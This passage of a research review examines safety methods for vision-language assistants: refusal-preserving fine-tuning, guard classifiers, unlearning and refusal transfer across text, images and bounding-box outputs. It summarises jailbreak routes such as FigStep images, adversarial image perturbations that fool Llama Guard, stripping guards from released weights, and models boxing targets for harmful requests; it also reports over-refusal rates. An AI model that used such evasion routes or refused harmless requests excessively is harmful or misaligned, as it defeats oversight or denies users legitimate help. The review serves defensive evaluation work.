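| MedQA (medicine) | 35.0 | 4.0 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
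| OpenOrca (general instructions) | 37.0 | 4.8 | 82.7 | 80.4 |

RefusalGuard prevented most of the safety loss but lowered accuracy by about two points. In a harsher test, the model was trained on ten harmful examples. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 70.5% with LoRA and 0.9% with RefusalGuard, but accuracy on GSM8K was nine points lower with RefusalGuard.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty. In a separate comparison on the same model, the attack success rate was 41% with no penalty, 12% with μ = 0.1, and 7% with μ = 0.5, the same as before fine-tuning. Average performance on ordinary tasks fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and then 74.9%.

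However, the accuracy figures need checking, because Asif and Amiri describe exact match as stricter than accuracy, yet their exact-match scores on GSM8K are higher than the accuracy scores in every case. They also don't test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model that had become too cautious could still do well on their tests.

Using the penalty in visual training would cause another problem, because it would discourage images from moving activations along the refusal directions at all. That could help an assistant like LLaVA-1.5, in which images make harmful requests look harmless. But a photograph of a bomb should sometimes move the activations towards refusal, and the penalty would also discourage the model from learning this. A developer would probably have to relax the penalty for harmful images and add image-text safety examples to teach the model when to refuse.

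## The case for a separate guard classifier

The first four approaches change the assistant itself. Supporters of guard classifiers argue that developers should instead leave the assistant alone and have a second model flag violations of the safety rules, which the service running the assistant can then block. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li et al., 2025) notes that retraining an assistant for safety can reduce its abilities, while adding a guard leaves its weights unchanged. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen et al., 2025) adds that retraining an assistant each time a problem appears is very expensive. With a separate guard, a company that changes its rules on medical advice could update only the guard.

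### One request through two checks

Suppose a user uploads the photograph of the neighbour's parcel and asks, "How do I pick this up without anyone noticing?" A service with two checks would handle the request like this:

1. The guard receives the photograph, the question and a numbered list of forbidden categories. If it outputs "unsafe", the service shows a standard message and the assistant never receives the request.
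2. If the guard outputs "safe", the assistant writes an answer or refuses.
3. The guard receives the photograph, the question and the answer. If the answer explains how to avoid being seen, the guard should output "unsafe" with the number of the category that covers theft, and the service withholds the answer.

Checking the output is often easier than checking the request because the answer can show what the user meant. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy "this" and attaches a picture of several objects. Whether the request is safe depends on which object the user means, and the answer will usually name it.

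However, most assistants display an answer as they write it, so a service that checks only complete answers must either make the user wait or risk showing harmful text before checking it.

### How the errors combine

As an example with invented rates, suppose the service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. The input check catches 60% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones. The assistant refuses half of the harmful requests that reach it and answers all the harmless ones. The output check catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones.

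| Stage | Harmful requests remaining | Harmless requests remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 9,900 |
| After the input check | 40 | 9,405 |
| After the assistant | 20 | 9,405 |
| After the output check | 2 | 9,217 |

Without the guard, 50 harmful answers would reach users. With it, only two do, but the service also blocks 683 harmless requests. If m₁ and m₂ are the two checks' miss rates, f₁ and f₂ their false alarm rates, and c the share of harmful requests that the assistant answers, then

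harmful requests that succeed = m₁ × c × m₂ = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2%

harmless requests blocked = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9%

With a second check, the overall miss rate is therefore the product of the two checks' miss rates, which is much lower, while the overall false alarm rate is close to the sum of their false alarm rates. Because harmful requests are rare in this example, about nine in ten of the requests the guard blocks are harmless.

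The first formula assumes that the two checks make independent errors. In practice, one model often does both checks, so a request that gets past the first may also get past the second. If the output check missed half of the harmful answers instead of a tenth, 10 would reach users.

The checks also add delay. If the input check takes 0.3 seconds, the answer 4 seconds and the output check 0.4 seconds, the user waits 4.7 seconds. Starting the answer during the input check would save 0.3 seconds, but the service would sometimes compute an answer and then discard it.

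### Guards that return a label

Llama Guard 3 Vision is Meta's guard classifier for conversations about images. Chi and colleagues fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision model on 22,500 examples of requests and 40,034 examples of answers. People wrote the requests, and Llama models wrote the answers, with jailbreaks used to elicit harmful ones. People or a much larger Llama model labeled the examples.

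The guard uses 13 categories, from violent crimes to false information about elections. During training, Chi and colleagues randomly removed categories that an example did not violate and shuffled the numbering, so the guard would learn to follow whatever list of categories it was given.

On Meta's internal test set, the guard caught 62% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. It caught 92% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless ones. GPT-4o, prompted with the same categories, caught 84% of the harmful requests but also flagged 49% of the harmless ones. When GPT-4o refused to classify a request, Chi and colleagues counted the refusal as an "unsafe" label, which may have raised both of its rates.

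Most papers on guards report an F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision P is the share of flagged items that are really harmful, and recall R is the share of harmful items that the guard flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 score of 73 out of 100 for classifying requests and 94 for classifying answers. F1 depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items in a test, so a guard with a high score could still produce mostly false alarms on a service that receives few harmful requests.

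Guards can do much worse on outside tests. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba about a competing design, tested Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter successor, on requests from eight image-safety test sets. Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 score of 47, with 78 on FigStep's images of text but only 13 on VLSBench, where the typed request gives little hint of the danger. LlavaGuard, a guard designed for images, had a similar average of 44 but the opposite pattern, with 22 on FigStep and 64 on VLSBench.

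ShieldGemma 2, a 4-billion-parameter guard from Google, also classifies images. It has only three categories: sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content. LlavaGuard's categories are finer and include self-harm, animal cruelty, and weapons or substance abuse. *HoliSafe* compares the guards on 748 images by converting every guard's labels to ShieldGemma 2's three categories. These are the F1 scores:

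| Guard | Sexual | Dangerous | Violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 76.1 | 48.8 | 19.9 |
| LlavaGuard | 79.9 | 72.8 | 61.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 82.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 22.8 | 0 | 0 |

Chi and colleagues warn that Llama Guard 3 Vision is not meant for classifying images alone, so the zeros are less alarming than they look. A photograph of a gun violates none of its categories unless someone asks for harmful help or gives it.

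The conversion also seems to penalise LlavaGuard for some correct labels, because it classes images of weapons as violent but converts LlavaGuard's "weapons or substance abuse" label to dangerous. LlavaGuard's scores are also uncertain because the text accompanying the comparison gives much higher ones.

### Guards that write out their reasoning

Newer guards write an explanation as well as a label. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) introduced one that reasons in writing before it classifies text and images. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, extended the method to video and audio with 181,000 training examples. They gave large models the correct labels and had them write the reasoning that leads to those labels. After supervised training on these examples, they used GRPO, the method behind SafeGRPO, on only the examples that the guard sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.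 The reward is

R = F × (A − C)

F is the same format check as in SafeGRPO. A is 0.5 for a correct label on the request plus 0.5 for a correct label on the answer. C is a penalty for length, which applies only when both labels are right:

C = β tanh(excess length / target length)

If β is 0.2 and the target is 300 tokens, a fully correct output of 600 tokens loses about 0.15 for length and gets a reward of about 0.85. An output with one wrong label gets 0.5 at any length, so the guard can still learn to reason at length about difficult cases.

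The table gives average F1 scores from the same paper. The middle column covers images alone and images with text.

| Guard | Text requests | Requests with images | Answers about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 62.8 | 38.8 | 42.7 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7B | 80.0 | 76.1 | 63.4 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni, 7B | 82.0 | 92.4 | 70.6 |

GuardReasoner-Omni's 92.4 probably overstates how well it would do on unfamiliar images. Four of the five image test sets come from the same projects as its training data. The fifth, HoliSafe's, takes many of its images from the training sets of three of those projects, so the guard may have been trained on some of them.

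ProGuard is designed to detect new kinds of harm that a guard with a fixed list of categories can miss. Yu and colleagues trained it on about 87,000 examples, split almost evenly between text, images, and text with images. Three models labelled each harmful example using 11 categories and 28 subcategories, and the researchers kept labels that at least two models agreed on. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning alone, so it did not copy another model's explanations. In some examples, they removed the correct category from the list and rewarded the guard for detecting that it was missing and suggesting a suitable name. They report that this improved detection of unlisted risks by 52.6% and descriptions of them by 64.8%.

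A guard could separate many of the safe and harmful examples in ProGuard's image-text data by recognising caption requests, without assessing harm. All the harmful requests come from BeaverTails-V, the dataset built for Safe RLHF-V, while the safe examples come from a collection for teaching models to caption images.

OmniGuard, trained on more than 210,000 examples, checks text, images, video and audio. It outputs a label, the violated categories and a written critique. It is meant to catch combinations such as the words "I want to fly" with a picture of someone standing on a rooftop. The 7-billion-parameter version had the best overall results for each medium in its developers' own tests.

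A guard's written explanation helps a human moderator check a decision or spot a rule the guard has misapplied, but it may not show how the guard reached its label. OmniGuard, for example, was trained on critiques that larger models wrote after receiving the correct label, so it learnt from justifications of known answers.

Reasoning doesn't always make a guard more accurate. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard labels text without writing out its reasoning. In GuardReasoner-Omni's comparison, it scored 84.3 on text requests in its more lenient setting, higher than any of the reasoning guards. GuardReasoner-VL's large lead over Llama Guard 4 on images may therefore come partly from its training data.

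The main drawback of reasoning is the time it takes. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) measured an average of 3.7 seconds per decision for ProGuard, so two checks would add more than seven seconds to every request.

### An image classifier inside the assistant

Some designs put the guard inside the assistant. *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (2024) added a component that outputs the type and level of risk. HoliSafe's simpler visual guard module is a two-layer network that classifies the image while the assistant writes its answer.

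To train it, the HoliSafe team collected 6,689 images. About two-thirds came from VLGuard, SPA-VL and LlavaGuard, and the rest were computer-generated. People and GPT-4o assigned each image to one of 18 subcategories and marked it safe or unsafe. GPT-4o then wrote requests and answers for all five combinations of safe and unsafe content. The training set has 10,215 request-answer pairs on 4,893 images, and the test set has 4,031 pairs on the remaining images.

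After the image vectors pass through the backbone, the assistant combines them into a single vector, which the module converts into a probability for each type of harm and for "safe". Training minimises the usual loss on the answer and the module's classification loss together, updating the encoder, the projector and LoRA matrices in the backbone. If the assistant processes the image before the question, the module classifies only the image, because the question can't affect the image vectors.

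The table compares versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two columns show attack success rates (%) on HoliSafe's own test, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last two show the percentage of safe answers on outside tests.

| Version | HoliSafe, average | HoliSafe, unsafe image with safe text | VLSBench | SIUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 70.9 | 6.6 | 21.6 |
| Tuned on VLGuard | 39.9 | 63.7 | 21.3 | 43.1 |
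| Tuned on SPA-VL | 40.5 | 68.8 | 27.0 | 43.7 |
| HoliSafe | 8.8 | 22.3 | 69.8 | 60.5 |

HoliSafe's training and test data come from the same process, so the outside tests matter more. They also show large gains. The model's average on four tests of general ability barely changed, from 52.3 to 52.4.

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the module. The module doesn't block anything, so it can affect answers only through the shared training. HoliSafe varied the module's size but did not report a version trained on the same data without it, so the broader dataset could explain most of the gain.

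They also varied the number of ordinary examples mixed with the safety data. Both rates below are percentages based on phrase matching.

| Ordinary examples | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 14.1 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
| 15,000 | 19.2 | 0.1 |

They chose 10,000, a roughly even mix. On these numbers alone, that seems a poor choice, since it cuts refusals by only 0.7 points and raises attack success by five. But HoliSafe's harmless requests may be too easy to reveal the kind of over-refusal that XSTest exposed when Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA on VLGuard alone.

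### Reading the assistant's activations

A guard that checks only the input may block a harmful request that the assistant would have handled well. For example, a user who mentions self-harm may need a supportive reply more than a standard error message. Li and Zhan's guard, OutGuard, therefore tries to block a request only if the assistant's answer would be harmful.

OutGuard reads the activations behind the answer and leaves the assistant's weights unchanged. At each layer, a small classifier gives more weight to the tokens that seem most relevant and combines them:

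z = Σ aᵢ hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the activation for token i, and aᵢ is its weight. The classifier then labels z as safe or unsafe. Refusals and warnings count as safe, even when the request is harmful. Li and Zhan keep only the layers that perform well on validation data, and those layers' classifiers vote on the final decision.

They trained OutGuard on 2,000 image-text pairs, using a fifth of them for validation. The table gives error rates in percent for two assistants.

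| Test | LLaVA 1.6, harmful answers missed | LLaVA 1.6, false alarms | Qwen 3.5, harmful answers missed | Qwen 3.5, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 5.5 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| New sources | 2.1 | 20.8 | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| Safe XSTest prompts with generated images | – | 58.4 | – | 63.2 |

OutGuard works well on familiar data, but it refuses about 60% of harmless XSTest requests, which is too many for most services. ProGuard refuses 78%.

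The comparisons on the other tests are biased towards OutGuard, because they count an input guard as wrong when it blocks a harmful request that the assistant would have refused. Li and Zhan partly correct for this by retraining one competing guard, LoD, with OutGuard's labels. On LLaVA and familiar sources, the retrained LoD had a false-alarm rate of 11.2%, compared with 7.5% for OutGuard, and missed 9.5% of harmful answers.

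OutGuard took about 0.2 seconds per decision and added 1.37 GB to LLaVA's 13.16 GB of memory. Li and Zhan say the check happens before the assistant produces its final response. But their formula uses activations from every token of the answer, so the service would apparently have to generate the whole answer and hold it back during the check.

*PGuard* describes a similar guard that also reads the activations of a frozen assistant and can score an answer as the assistant writes it. A developer can set a separate threshold for each type of harm. Of the unsafe answers it detected, the guard flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. On a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, it added between 0.8% and 2.3% to the total processing time. Its best version averaged an F1 score of 74 on eight image-safety test sets, compared with 47 for Llama Guard 4. These are Alibaba's own results, which other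 groups have yet to confirm.

### Policy mismatch, false alarms and running costs

A guard's categories may not match the developer's policy. Llama Guard 3 Vision, for example, classes specialised medical advice as unsafe, which would block much of what a hospital's assistant needs to say. The hospital could delete that category from the list, because the guard was trained with categories removed and shuffled. Adding a new rule, such as allowing dosage questions from nurses but not from patients, is harder. That training doesn't teach the guard to apply a distinction it has never seen, so the hospital would need to test the rule and perhaps fine-tune the guard.

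False alarms are partly a labelling problem. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLSU* that existing methods fail to separate clearly unsafe content from borderline cases, so they either block too much or miss real harm. Separate thresholds for each topic let a service be strict about weapons and lenient about medical questions. PGuard's false alarm rate was at most 0.6% on ordinary image requests, but those requests came from general datasets and would include few that sound dangerous. Tuned assistants also refuse harmless requests, so a fair comparison would test them and guard classifiers on the same sensitive-sounding questions.

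Running a second model can take a lot of compute. Llama Guard 3 Vision has more parameters than LLaVA-1.5-7B and would run twice for each request. One alternative is to run a fast guard on everything and send only what it flags to a slower reasoning guard, which PGuard supports. If the fast guard flags 2% of requests and the second check takes four seconds, the second check adds an average of only 0.08 seconds per request. The second guard can correct false alarms, but it doesn't receive the harmful requests that the first one missed.

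### Attackers who have the weights

Publishing a guard's weights helps attackers evade it. Chi and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 Vision's weights to compute slight changes to images, and the share of harmful requests the guard labelled safe rose from 21% to 70%. The guard was more robust when checking the assistant's responses, where the share of harmful ones it labelled safe rose from 6% to 22%. They recommend using both checks and also training the assistant itself for safety, so that an attacker has to defeat both the guard and the assistant.

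A separate guard gives no protection once users can download the assistant, because they can run it without the guard. OutGuard and PGuard have the same weakness, since they are removable additions to an unchanged model. HoliSafe's training changes the assistant's weights, so the learnt refusals would remain even if a user deleted its module. A determined user could still remove the refusals with further fine-tuning, but that takes more effort than leaving out a guard. A company that keeps its assistant on its own servers can therefore rely much more heavily on a guard than one that releases the weights.

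## Do refusals carry over to inputs and outputs absent from training?

No training set covers every way of asking for something harmful, so a safety-tuned assistant has to refuse requests unlike those it was trained on. A harmful request may come as an image when the training examples were text. It may involve a kind of harm the examples left out, or ask the assistant to mark a point on a photograph instead of writing an answer. Refusals have carried over well in some tests and hardly at all in others.

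### From text-only refusals to requests with images

Zong and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on Bianchi and colleagues' text-only safety data and another on VLGuard. They also trained both copies on the same 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's data. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered without a refusal phrase.

| Test | Original | Text-only safety data | VLGuard |
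|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, plain | 6.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AdvBench, with suffix | 78.27 | 8.90 | 13.08 |
| VLGuard, safe images with unsafe instructions | 87.46 | 85.13 | 0.90 |
| VLGuard, unsafe images | 72.62 | 56.57 | 0.23 |
| FigStep | 90.40 | 87.00 | 0.00 |

The text-only data worked at least as well as VLGuard on text-only requests. It did little when the request included an image, even in the third row, where the harm is in the typed instruction and text training should have helped most.

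Part of that failure may come from the subject matter, because VLGuard's test questions are more similar to its own training questions than to Bianchi and colleagues' data. The ordinary examples may also have contributed. Every refusal in the text-only version came without an image, while most of LLaVA's ordinary examples pair an image with a helpful answer, so a model could lower its loss by treating an image as a sign to comply. Zong and colleagues could have tested this by combining the text-only refusals with text-only ordinary examples, but they did not.

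### The same content as text and as an image

A cleaner comparison keeps the content the same and changes only the medium. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 20,531 images of seven subjects: pornography, blood, insulting gestures, alcohol, cigarettes, guns and knives. They had LLaVA-NeXT caption each one, then told three assistants to describe the toxic content of either the image or the caption. They also gave the captions to the assistants' backbones. Their measure, the defence success rate, is the share of inputs for which a judge model found no toxic response. These are the averages over the seven subjects, in percent:

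| Assistant | Backbone, caption | Assistant, caption | Assistant, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 33.8 | 33.0 | 0.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 23.5 | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 75.9 | 74.6 | 4.5 |

Visual training barely changed how the assistants handled captions, so forgetting can't explain the last column. Poor image recognition can't explain all of it either, because a model of the same family, LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6), had already described the content of these images in text.

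Not all of the low refusal rates in the last column indicate dangerous behavior, though. Describing a photograph of a wine glass or a kitchen knife is usually harmless, and refusing would annoy people. The gap between the refusal rates for captions and images is the evidence that refusals don't fully carry over, because a sensible policy would treat the two alike.

### Where the refusal starts inside the model

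Xu and colleagues trace the gap to particular layers of the backbone. To find them, they applied the model's output layer to the activations at every layer, which gives a provisional probability for each possible next word. They then measured how much each word gained from one layer to the next:

Dⱼ(word) = log( Pⱼ(word) / Pⱼ₋₁(word) )

If the probability of "sorry" rises from 0.001 to 0.02 between two layers, D is log 20, or about 3. Xu and colleagues take the refusal to begin at the first layer where an apologetic word gains more than any other word.

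At those layers, the model also paid the most attention to the toxic words in a caption. When the researchers blocked attention to those words in five layers at a time, refusals fell most when the blocked layers were the ones where refusals begin. In the same layers, the similarity between each image's activations and its caption's was well below the match score that CLIP, a separate image-text model, gave the pair.

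That last comparison is weak, since similarities in CLIP's space and inside a language model aren't on the same scale. Xu and colleagues got better evidence by intervening directly. They added the caption's average activation to each of the image's activations, and the assistants refused more toxic images, especially when the addition was in the layers they had identified. Those layers can therefore produce a refusal when an image is present, if the content is in a form they respond to. But the added vector contains information from the caption, so the test can't show that misalignment was the only problem with the original image vectors.

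### Aligning images with captions during training

The remedy, text-guided alignment (TGA), changes visual training itself. Ordinary visual training rewards the model only for its answer. TGA also rewards it for representing an image much as it represents a caption of that image. The training data is LLaVA's, with no images chosen to teach refusals. For each image, one model writes a caption and another retrieves a related sentence from a collection of about 1.16 million. The assistant receives the retrieved sentence, the image and the instruction, and the extra loss at each layer is

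−cos(I, C) + log( 1 + exp( cos(R, C) − cos(I, C) ) )

I, C and R are the average activations for the image, the caption and the retrieved sentence, and cos is cosine similarity. The first term encourages the image to be similar to its caption. The second penalises the model if the image is no closer to the caption than the retrieved sentence is, which discourages the model from copying that sentence. If the retrieved sentence has a similarity of 0.4 to the caption and training raises the image's similarity from 0.3 to 0.6, the loss falls from about 0.44 to about 0.

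On the seven subjects, the TGA model's defence success rate averaged 21%, compared with 0.9% for LLaVA-1.6 on the same Mistral backbone. Mistral itself averaged 34% on the captions, so the TGA model reached about 60% of its backbone's rate on text. On general visual tests, it scored about the same as a LLaVA model trained on the same data.

The collection includes 5,000 toxic sentences, so the model might sometimes refuse because of a toxic sentence it retrieved rather than because of the image. When Xu and colleagues removed the retrieved text, the TGA model was still safer than LLaVA-1.5. Giving retrieved text to LLaVA-1.5 hardly made it safer.

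### Unlearning in one medium and testing in the other

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in both directions. They applied Chakraborty and colleagues' unlearning loss to three assistants that feed images into the backbone differently. LLaVA-1.5 projects the image vectors into the input, InstructBLIP first compresses them to 32 vectors, and IDEFICS uses cross-attention layers.

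After unlearning on text, all three models complied with fewer than 5% of FigStep's images. After unlearning on image-text attacks, they resisted further attacks of that kind, but the effect on typed requests varied. The first two columns below show this effect on 72 typed requests, and the last two show how the text-unlearned models did on a new set of images containing harmful text. All numbers are attack success rates in percent.

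| Assistant | Typed requests, phrase matching | Typed requests, Llama Guard | New images, phrase matching | New images, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.6 → 40.3 | 36.1 → 13.9 | 69.2 | 16.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 95.2 → 3.1 | 15.3 → 2.8 | 57.7 | 19.2 |
| IDEFICS | 100 → 31.9 | 31.9 → 9.7 | 64.4 | 39.4 |

Balaji and colleagues conclude that unlearning transfers better from text to vision than from vision to text, but the tests for the two directions weren't equivalent. FigStep's images of printed words are about as close to text as an image can be. The 72 typed requests include some that a good assistant might answer, such as one about the materials that mining companies use for controlled demolitions. Some of the responses from LLaVA and IDEFICS that still count as successful attacks may therefore be reasonable answers.

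Chakraborty and colleagues' results point the same way and don't have that problem. After unlearning on FigStep's images, LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered 32% of harmful typed requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, down from 48%, as measured by phrase matching. Textual unlearning cut the rate to 4% and also worked against image-text attacks, but FigStep's narrower range of harms may explain part of the difference.

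The claim that the unlearning is shallow is based on the new images, which present harmful requests in 11 styles, including role-play, obfuscated wording and other languages. The models that had resisted FigStep failed to refuse most of them. Balaji and colleagues describe this as recovering 58% to 69% of the suppressed behavior, but these figures are only the rates at which the unlearned models failed to refuse. They don't report the original models' results on the same images, so we can't tell how much of the behavior returned. The rates also don't fit the stated total of 90 images, since 69.2% of 90 is 62.3, not a whole number. Nearly all of them would fit a total of 104.

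LLaVA's activations support the same reading. The researchers compared them before and after text unlearning, using a similarity score on which 1 means no change. The score for harmful images was 0.95, even though the attack success rate on FigStep had fallen from 86% to 1%. Unlearning had evidently changed what the model wrote much more than how it represented the images.

### Choosing which parts to unlearn

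Balaji and colleagues propose a fix called CrossInf, which restricts unlearning to the parts of the backbone most likely to affect the other medium. It uses an influence function, which estimates how training on one example would change the loss on another. For each LoRA-adapted matrix, CrossInf estimates how strongly unlearning in one medium would affect a small set of examples in the other. It then trains only the highest-scoring matrices, between 10% and 50% of them in the tests. Developers therefore still have to collect some data from the other medium, though it is used only for scoring.

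When Llama Guard classified the responses, CrossInf cut LLaVA's attack success rate on the 72 typed requests from 13.9% to 1.4%, and the other two assistants' rates to zero. LLaVA's rate rose slightly under phrase matching, from 40.3% to 43.1%. Balaji and colleagues explain that LLaVA often produced broken text that was harmless but contained no refusal phrase.

The results on the new images depend heavily on the percentage of matrices trained. With 10% trained, InstructBLIP failed to refuse 13.5% of the images. With 30% trained, it failed to refuse 63.5%, more than with ordinary unlearning. The paper highlights whichever percentage worked best for each model on those same images, so a developer couldn't count on similar results with new attacks.

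### Why the text-only results disagree

Zong and colleagues found that text-only training barely helped with images, and two other groups found that it helped a great deal. All of these results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Text-only training | Test | Attack success before (%) | After (%) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied refusals, Zong and colleagues | FigStep | 90.4 | 87.0 | Phrase matching |
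| Unlearning, Chakraborty and colleagues | Jailbreak in Pieces | 91.0 | 8.0 | Phrase matching |
| Unlearning, Balaji and colleagues | FigStep | 86 | 1 | Phrase matching |
| Unlearning, Balaji and colleagues | New images of text | Not reported | 69.2 | Phrase matching |

The first and third rows have the same assistant, test and type of measure, so the difference in results must come from the training. The training objective may explain it. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that training a model to give a fixed refusal makes it memorise the training prompts, while training it away from harmful answers leaves it freer to generalise. But VLGuard also teaches models to copy refusals, and it cut FigStep's success rate to zero without containing any FigStep images. Training a model to copy refusals can therefore generalise, at least when the refusals are paired with images.

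The ordinary examples also differed. In their text-only versions, both unlearning groups used only text, so nothing in training linked images with compliance. Zong and colleagues' version included thousands of examples that did. None of these papers tests each objective with each kind of ordinary data, which would show whether the objective or the data matters more.

The last two rows use the same model, so the gap between them comes from the choice of test. That choice also limits what the successes prove. Most of the image tests for textual unlearning express the harm in typed or printed words, but the photographs used by Xu and colleagues don't. Xu and colleagues tested an unlearned model on these photographs, and it defended against only 4% to 21% of them, depending on the subject. They describe the model's training as textual unlearning but call the model "Unlearn-FigS", which is Chakraborty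 and colleagues' name for the version trained on FigStep's images. It is therefore unknown how textual unlearning would do on photographs of guns or blood.

Architecture matters in the other direction, from images to text, where InstructBLIP did far better than LLaVA. Balaji and colleagues attribute this to InstructBLIP's 32-vector bottleneck. That explanation is a guess worth testing on more models, because they tested only one assistant of each design and all three assistants use different encoders.

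The measures of attack success differ enough to change a conclusion. Balaji and colleagues had three people label a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. Phrase matching caught 72% of the answers that people judged unsafe, and 69% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. With Llama Guard, 90% of the flagged answers were unsafe, but it caught only 51% of the unsafe answers, and after unlearning it missed 74% of them. A near-zero attack success rate from Llama Guard alone is therefore poor evidence that an unlearned model is safe. Unlearning did help, however, as attack success fell by about 36 points when measured with the human labels.

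### From familiar harms to a new one

A dataset with nine subcategories of harm will miss many others. Zong and colleagues tested one omission by fine-tuning two copies of LLaVA-1.5-7B, each on 500 VLGuard images and 5,000 ordinary examples. They chose the VLGuard images at random for one copy and removed the privacy examples for the other. The model trained without privacy examples still refused every request about private images in the VLGuard test set.

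This result is encouraging, but the test of generalisation is easy. The same GPT-4V prompt produced the training and test questions, so those in the "new" category were similar in style to those the model had trained on. VLGuard also contains safe photographs paired with requests for personal details about the people in them. If the researchers removed only images labelled as private, some of those requests stayed in the training data. The test covers one category on one model and includes no harmless questions about similar photographs, so it cannot show whether the model had started refusing those too.

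### From written answers to coordinates

Many assistants can now answer with a point or a box on an image, a skill known as visual grounding. Software may act on that output without anyone reading it. A program that operates a computer can click on the box, and a robot can move towards it.

In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals extend to requests for image coordinates. They built 15,401 matched pairs of prompts, each pairing a request for a written answer with a request for coordinates, using the same harmful question and image. In one pair, the question is where in a room someone could inject drugs unnoticed by staff. The base model refused to answer in writing but drew a box when asked for one.

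The pairs come from three sources. VLSU, Palaskar and colleagues' dataset, supplied 659 direct harms, each with a harmless image and a harmful request. BBQ-V supplied 14,578 questions, such as which group of people uses drugs, that can be answered from the image only by relying on a stereotype. For the last 164, the researchers reversed safety rules for robots from Asimov-2.0. For example, a rule against letting objects roll off a conveyor belt became a request to injure someone by letting them roll off.

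The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused.

| Source and form of answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | VisionReasoner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSU, written | 93.6 | 56.8 | 45.3 | 78.0 | 41.0 |
| VLSU, coordinates | 74.1 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| BBQ-V, written | 88.9 | 73.4 | 42.3 | 88.8 | 86.1 |
| BBQ-V, coordinates | 40.9 | 5.3 | 21.8 | 15.0 | 0.6 |
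| Asimov-2.0, written | 86.0 | 27.4 | 39.6 | 45.7 | 20.1 |
| Asimov-2.0, coordinates | 39.6 | 3.7 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 3.0 |

Every model refused less often when asked for coordinates, by an average of 31 to 59 points depending on the source. The true gap may be larger, because the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, counted an empty output or a box on a clearly irrelevant object as a refusal, even if the model had only failed to find the target.

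VisionReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives coordinates. On BBQ-V, that reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, yet the model still marked someone in over 99% of cases. This pattern was much weaker on the other two sources, where the reasoning rarely included any objection.

### Telling the model how to refuse

A model asked for coordinates in a fixed format has no obvious way to refuse. To test whether this was the whole problem, Shayegani and colleagues tried two system prompts. One told the model to refuse dangerous or unethical requests. The other added that the model could refuse by returning dummy coordinates for a tiny box in the corner of the image.

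With the second prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 39.6% to 73.2% on Asimov-2.0. Qwen3-VL rose from 9.7% to 39.5% on VLSU but fell from 15.0% to 11.8% on BBQ-V, and VisionReasoner stayed below 5% throughout. The prompt also made Qwen3-VL refuse 43.7% of harmless VLSU questions when asked for written answers, up from none. The format was therefore part of the difficulty for some models, but giving them a way to refuse didn't close the gap for any of them.

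### Training with refusals in the new form

Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B, updating only the backbone. The main mixture for Qwen3-VL had 120 refusals, 100 of them to requests for bounding boxes, along with 1,400 harmless but sensitive requests and 1,548 ordinary grounding tasks. For the harmless requests, the researchers trained on the model's own earlier answers, keeping only correct ones that weren't refusals.

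They also trained versions without some of this data. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-VL, and PointArena is a test of ordinary pointing.

| Safety data | VLSU, boxes refused | BBQ-V, boxes refused | VLSU, answers refused | PointArena success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.7 | 15.0 | 78.0 | 65.5 |
| Both forms | 96.5 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 65.4 |
| Written answers only | 1.8 | 0.0 | 86.5 | 65.9 |
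| Boxes only | 94.2 | 91.7 | 95.6 | 68.2 |

Refusals learnt for boxes carried over to written answers, but not the reverse. When asked for boxes, the model trained to refuse requests for written answers was less safe than the original model.

The comparison is less even than it looks in the table, because the written-answer version was trained on only 20 refusals, all about direct harm. Its zero on BBQ-V therefore partly reflects having no training on stereotypes. VLSU is the fairer test. Shayegani and colleagues point out that the 20 examples were enough to raise written refusals there from 78.0% to 86.5%, so a shortage of examples can't easily explain the 1.8%.

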